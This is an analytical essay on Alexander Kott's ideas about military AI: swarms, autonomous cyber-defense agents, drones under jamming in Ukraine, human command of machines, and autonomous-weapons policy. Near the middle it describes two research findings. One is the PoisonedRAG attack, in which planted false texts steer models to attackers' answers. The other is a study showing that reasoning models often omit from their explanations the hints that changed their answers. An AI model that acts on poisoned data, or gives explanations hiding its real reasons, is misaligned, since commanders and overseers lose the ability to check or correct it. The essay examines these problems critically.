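Tasks also have to be divided among the machines in a large swarm, and Kott and Stump suggested leaving this partly to chance. If 100 machines each take on a task with probability 0.3, about 30 will do it, with a typical deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.6 machines. With 10,000 machines, about 3,000 will do it, with a typical deviation of 46, so the error falls from about 15 percent of the target to 1.5 percent. The method doesn't require keeping track of individual machines, and it works best for the very large groups Kott expected.

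Berman, Halasz and colleagues (2009), in *Optimized Stochastic Policies for Task Allocation in Swarms of Robots*, let the machines keep switching between tasks. If 3 percent of the machines on task A move to task B each minute, and 7 percent of those on B move to A, the swarm settles at 70 percent on A and 30 percent on B. Doubling both rates makes it settle about twice as fast, but also doubles the number of machines wasting time and power travelling between tasks. Berman and colleagues looked for the best compromise between speed and waste, and tested their rates in a simulation of 250 robots surveying four buildings.

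The switching restores the proportions after losses without any messages between robots, but it cannot restore the number of robots on each task. If the enemy destroys 20 of the 100 machines, only 24 of the remaining 80 will end up on task B. To get back to 30, each machine's probability of working on task B must rise to 0.375, and someone must learn of the losses and tell the survivors. In Berman and colleagues' design, a central controller calculates the rates and broadcasts them. Jamming can block both the reports of losses and the broadcast, leaving the swarm with an outdated plan.

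### A defender with no one to call

Kott's clearest example of a machine that must act on its own is the program he wanted to put on military computers to fight malware. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future*, argued that no other intelligent machine would survive without one. Jamming is only part of the reason the program must act alone. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, pointed out that one of the first things sophisticated malware may do is cut or fake the computer's messages to the center monitoring it. A remote defender could then see nothing wrong, even without jamming. An attack on a moving vehicle may also need a response within seconds.

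Kott chaired a NATO research group that drew up a general design for an autonomous cyber-defense program. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) requires the program's destructive actions to follow rules of engagement. A human controller should be able to watch, redirect and update the program whenever there is a communications link to it. Kott's 2023 chapter adds that in exceptional cases the program might have to switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself.

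The group also accepted the risk to friendly computers, and the reasoning resembles a calculation of expected loss. If p is the probability that malware is present, L is the loss if nobody stops it, and D is the expected damage from the defense, the program should act when pL is greater than D, assuming the defense works. When L includes a vehicle's crew, even a small p can justify drastic action. The enemy can exploit this by planting harmless traces that raise the program's estimate of p until it disables a healthy vehicle.

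By 2023 Kott was also describing a division of labor between a remote center and a local program. The center would usually be more capable, and the local program would take over when the center could not respond, with a clear procedure for handing control back and forth. AI has since become much better at some of this work. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, programs found and repaired software flaws without human help. However, they had large cloud computing budgets, and no malware was attacking them.

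### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested Kott's reasoning on a huge scale. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent. As Kott expected, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer small attack drones. The two main technical responses to jamming have been quite different.

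Russian forces began widely using drones guided by optical fiber in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fiber, often 10 kilometers or longer, that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fiber, and the drone sends out no radio signal for the enemy to trace. The spool adds weight, the fiber can snag or break, and the drone can't fly farther from the pilot than the fiber reaches. Still, the fiber gets around jamming without making the drone more intelligent. Kott's argument assumed that the enemy could jam any available link.

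The other answer, onboard guidance, is closer to what Kott had in mind. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. The drone's computer looks for the same patch of image in each new frame and steers to keep it centered, so the drone can finish its attack after losing the signal. This covers the most vulnerable part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The gain is large even though the computer's task is narrow, since the pilot has already found and identified the target.

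Swarms have made less progress than the word's popularity suggests. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the war's most overused words, routinely applied to large Russian attacks with Shahed long-range drones. Drones that follow separate routes to the same city are not a swarm, however many there are. Russia sent 96 strike drones in one attack in August 2026, and Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used coordination software made by the company Swarmer more than 100 times. They usually flew three drones together and sometimes eight, and the company had tested 25. Choosing tasks at random would work badly with three drones, because if each chose a task with probability 0.3, all three would pass it up about a third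 of the time.

Simple autonomy has therefore done one important job that Kott's argument made seem harder than it was. He and Stump wrote that without the intelligence to outwit an enemy, battle things "will not survive long enough to be useful." A cheap attack drone doesn't need to survive. Its pilot supplies the judgment and can launch another if jamming brings it down. People also do much of the adapting by redesigning the drones between missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes how quickly the technology changes and reports the Ukrainian military's warning that faster innovation, including in AI and autonomous systems, is crucial for survival.

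Expendability helps much less when a machine has to stay in place or bring something back, as a supply vehicle, a robot evacuating the wounded or a sensor guarding a road does. The US Army is developing machines for several of these jobs. The Washington Times (2026) reported a demonstration in which an uncrewed vehicle towed and fired a mine-clearing charge on its own while a quadcopter laid smoke. The two machines divided the work usefully, but a demonstration doesn't include an enemy trying to deceive or capture them. Kott forecast fully intelligent movers, munitions and information collectors for between 2035 and 2050, so the war in Ukraine has not refuted him. The war has shown that an army can get a great deal out of drones long before then, as long as it has enough pilots and can accept losing the machines.

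## Can people command machines they do not understand?

In Ukraine, one pilot usually flies one drone at a time. Kott expected forces in which machines would far outnumber people. In their 2017 article, he and Alberts asked how anyone could command such forces, and they divided the work between humans and machines function by function.

### Who does what

When people command, they set goals vaguely, leave much unspoken, and let personal agendas and groupthink interfere. Kott and Alberts expected machines to stick to stated goals and to point out any that conflict. But machines need more precise goals than people like to provide, and Kott and Alberts predicted that commanders would find providing them "difficult and infuriating." For example, an order to secure a bridge might have to specify that the bridge should not be destroyed, which a lieutenant would assume. Kott and Alberts also thought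 machines would be bad at the informal side of command, in which people set up ad hoc groups, discover who is good at what, and swap jobs.

They favored machines for control, or changing the plan during an operation, because machines recalculate quickly and have no attachment to earlier decisions. Surprises disorient people, who may also wait for approval from above before changing course.

People and machines would share the work of sensemaking, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it. Machines would sort data faster and more consistently, calculate predictions more rigorously and compare more options. But they would be less likely to notice a clever deception, and could make sense of a situation only if it fitted their existing models. People would contribute experience, intuition and unconventional ideas, and would handle the emotions and politics of a decision.

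Execution includes coordinating with others over timing and shared resources. Kott and Alberts assigned this coordination mostly to people because it depends on trust, bargaining and a sense of what others want but haven't said.

They offered no measurements for these judgments, and some now look wrong. They repeatedly called machines "unbiased," which may be accurate for a program that applies fixed rules but not for one trained on human examples. Machines have also learned to bargain. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, and scored more than twice the human average.

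Kott and Alberts's concern about trust and explanation has held up better. Machines are most useful where they work fastest or consider the most possibilities, but people are least able to check them there. A commander who can't follow a machine's reasoning must either accept its recommendation without checking it or redo the work and lose the time the machine saved. An enemy may also have broken into the machine and altered what it perceives. Armies try to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, which requires trust, and Kott and Alberts left open how this should apply to machines.

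Kott gave explanation less space in his later papers. In 2018 and 2019 he described humans and machines as "largely opaque to each other," but did little more than list trust and transparency among research topics. He said more in interviews. He told AFCEA that AI must be able to explain itself, and that his laboratory was taking part in a DARPA program on explainable AI. He also wanted machines to read people, and described work on using brain signals to detect which task a person wanted done.

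### More than anyone can read

Even a good explanation uses up some of a soldier's cognitive bandwidth. In 2016 Kott and colleagues wrote that this bandwidth, not radio capacity, "will emerge as the most severe constraint." In 2018 Kott softened the prediction to "may become" and extended it to machines, which also need relevant information of a manageable size.

As a made-up example, suppose a million things in a square kilometer each send 1 megabit per second, or a trillion bits per second in total. A person who reads 240 words a minute, at five letters to a word and eight bits to a letter, takes in 160 bits per second. Together, the things send about six billion times as much as the person can read.

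The reduction that the 2015 planning meeting conjectured, printed as "10E15," is about 160,000 times the ratio in the example if it means 10¹⁵. (In computer notation, 10E15 would mean 10¹⁶, making the gap ten times wider.) Reducing a trillion bits per second by a factor of 10¹⁵ would leave one bit every 17 minutes. For a larger battlefield of 1,000 square kilometers, the same assumptions give a ratio of about six trillion, which is still 160 times too small. The participants probably meant to express how enormous the task was, not to calculate it.

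Kott's ranking of the two limits works well for text but less well for pictures. Even a link that jamming has slowed to 0.1 megabits per second carries text 625 times as fast as a person can read it. People grasp a picture at a glance, but sending one over such a link can take more than a minute.

More information can also delay a decision. At the Hudson event, one speaker said that people who are 60 percent sure often keep looking for the one fact that would raise that to 80 or 90 percent, and sometimes never decide. Software therefore has to choose nearly everything a commander sees, and at a ratio of six billion to one, nobody can check what it left out.

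### Talking to machines

In 2018, Kott thought machines could not converse well enough for a commander to question them about their choices. He wrote that question-answering programs worked well on large, stable and fairly accurate collections such as encyclopedias, but could not support a continuing dialogue in which soldiers and machines develop a shared picture of the situation. He told AFCEA that the programs could handle only one question at a time.

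This claim is out of date, because language models can discuss a task at length, remember earlier questions and answers, and ask for clarification. The Army laboratory's robots can now exchange information with soldiers in ordinary language, for example about battle damage, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025). Long conversations can still go wrong. Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), found that 15 models did 39 percent worse on average when users revealed a task bit by bit than when they gave it all at once. Those models are now old, and they could hold a dialogue, though unreliably.

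Kott also argued that question answering would fail on battlefield data because they change quickly and the enemy falsifies them. Changing data are now much less of a problem. A program can search a database for the latest reports and give them to a language model along with the question, so engineers don't have to retrain the model for every new report.

Falsified data are still a serious problem. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a database of millions, written so that the search would find them. The models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. Newer models may be better at detecting false texts, but a false report sent from a captured radio can look exactly like a true one. A soldier could have a long and sensible conversation with a machine whose answers are based on false information from the enemy.

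### Whether explanations help

A machine can also give a convincing explanation that leaves out the real reason for its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, but a commander still can't judge an explanation by its fluency.

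DARPA's program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, built systems that explained their decisions and tested them with users. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Soldiers under fire would have even less attention to spare than these users did.

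The Army laboratory tried displays that people could take in quickly. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) describes a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad and uses icons to show its plan, the reason for it and the predicted outcome. In a related experiment from 2016, Mercado and colleagues had people choose between plans a program suggested for a group of uncrewed vehicles. People chose better, and took no longer, when the program showed more of its reasoning and predictions. By 2025 the laboratory was developing tools to show soldiers when and why a robot departs from its plan, though the Army's announcement gives no trial results.

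Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, perhaps because people overruled it at the wrong times. This is a problem for the 2017 division of labor, which relies on people to oversee machines at jobs the machines do better.

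Teams of people and AI did better at creating things. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals using AI developed product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. Planning a battle involves some creative work of this kind, but military planners, unlike the product developers, face an enemy who is trying to mislead them.

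The Army's research goals have not changed much. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) still has AI search data and explore possible outcomes while humans supply common sense and resolve ethical dilemmas. It also proposes research on "calibrated trust," which means relying on a machine only as far as its performance justifies.

### Who decides to attack

Misplaced trust matters most when a machine's proposed action would kill someone. Kott wrote that human soldiers would control munitions, but in the same papers he wrote that direct control of intelligent things becomes "impossible or limited" to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action. In 2019 he went further and told the Hudson Institute audience that he expected "the end of a traditional command and control." He doubted that anyone could command a force of several "species," some of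 which follow laws and intentions that humans can't always understand.

These statements are consistent if machines choose their own routes, formations and sensors, within goals and rules that people set, and a person decides whether to attack. Kott described a similar arrangement to AFCEA, in which munitions would evade defenses and converge on a target together, but a human would select the target.

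This reading is harder to defend when the person has no real chance to judge the attack. If software has reduced billions of bits to the word "tank," a soldier who approves the strike is mostly approving the label. Suppose a swarm finds 100 possible targets in ten minutes and each takes two minutes to check. The army would need 20 people to keep up, and a person working alone would have six seconds for each target.

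Kott made exceptions where humans are too slow. He let the cyber-defense program delete software without human approval, and told AFCEA that defenses against electronic attack must act within milliseconds under human-written rules. At the Hudson event, he predicted combat between intelligent munitions. If both sides' munitions react in milliseconds, the same reasoning would justify removing humans from decisions to attack.

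### The case against relying on human supervisors

An audience member at the Hudson event doubted that human supervision would work even at a slower pace. The questioner argued that AI is brittle and makes mistakes no human would. One program kept mistaking huskies for wolves because the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. The questioner asked how people could correct such machines without slowing everything down or becoming inattentive, like the driver whose autopilot runs into a truck.

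The husky example shows how an explanation can help. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad model and showed its results to 27 machine learning students, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures the model relied on, only three still did.

An air-defense crew has no time to study pictures like that. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board review found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

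Kott did not respond to the questioner. Colonel Kojac replied that the military needed people who understood AI, and that even autonomous systems would have human commanders and maintainers. Schneider expected "pitfalls and disasters" along with rapid progress. There is some evidence that understanding AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated task, sometimes with advice from AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more relied on it more appropriately. But the participants were ordinary adults, not tired soldiers, and knowing about AI doesn't keep a supervisor alert through hours when nothing goes wrong.

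The laws of war require commanders to judge whether a target is military and whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. Campaigners for a treaty argue that even an alert commander can't judge an attack properly if a machine will choose its target, time and place later. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. Kott described machines as opaque to show that AI had to improve, but opacity in weapons is also an argument for banning them.

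Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders don't know exactly what their soldiers are thinking either, so they rely on training, testing and discipline. Testing can make up for a lack of understanding as long as the war resembles the tests, but the enemy has good reason to make it different. Defenders can also reply that rivals won't restrain themselves. In 2018 Kott told Defense News that there was "strong suspicion" that other powers might not follow American policy. An army might want autonomous weapons for that reason, but it would still need a way to control them.

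### Policy in late 2026

American policy requires less human control than Kott envisions, with soldiers controlling every munition. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve every target. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover Kott's cyber-defense program.

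In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. That set a deadline in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the changes shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

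The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would keep the phrase about human judgment, which has lacked a clear definition, but add more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a weapon down. The systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets, which would help investigators only if the systems had actually used the recorded logic. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries," as Kott would have wanted, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

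The committee's draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon has set near-term deadlines for organizing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. These plans come seven years after Kott predicted the end of traditional command and control.

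The international ban that Kott assumed in 2018 does not exist. Before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the conference makes decisions by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the participants agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. For now, whether a human controls a munition depends mostly on the policy of the country that fires it.
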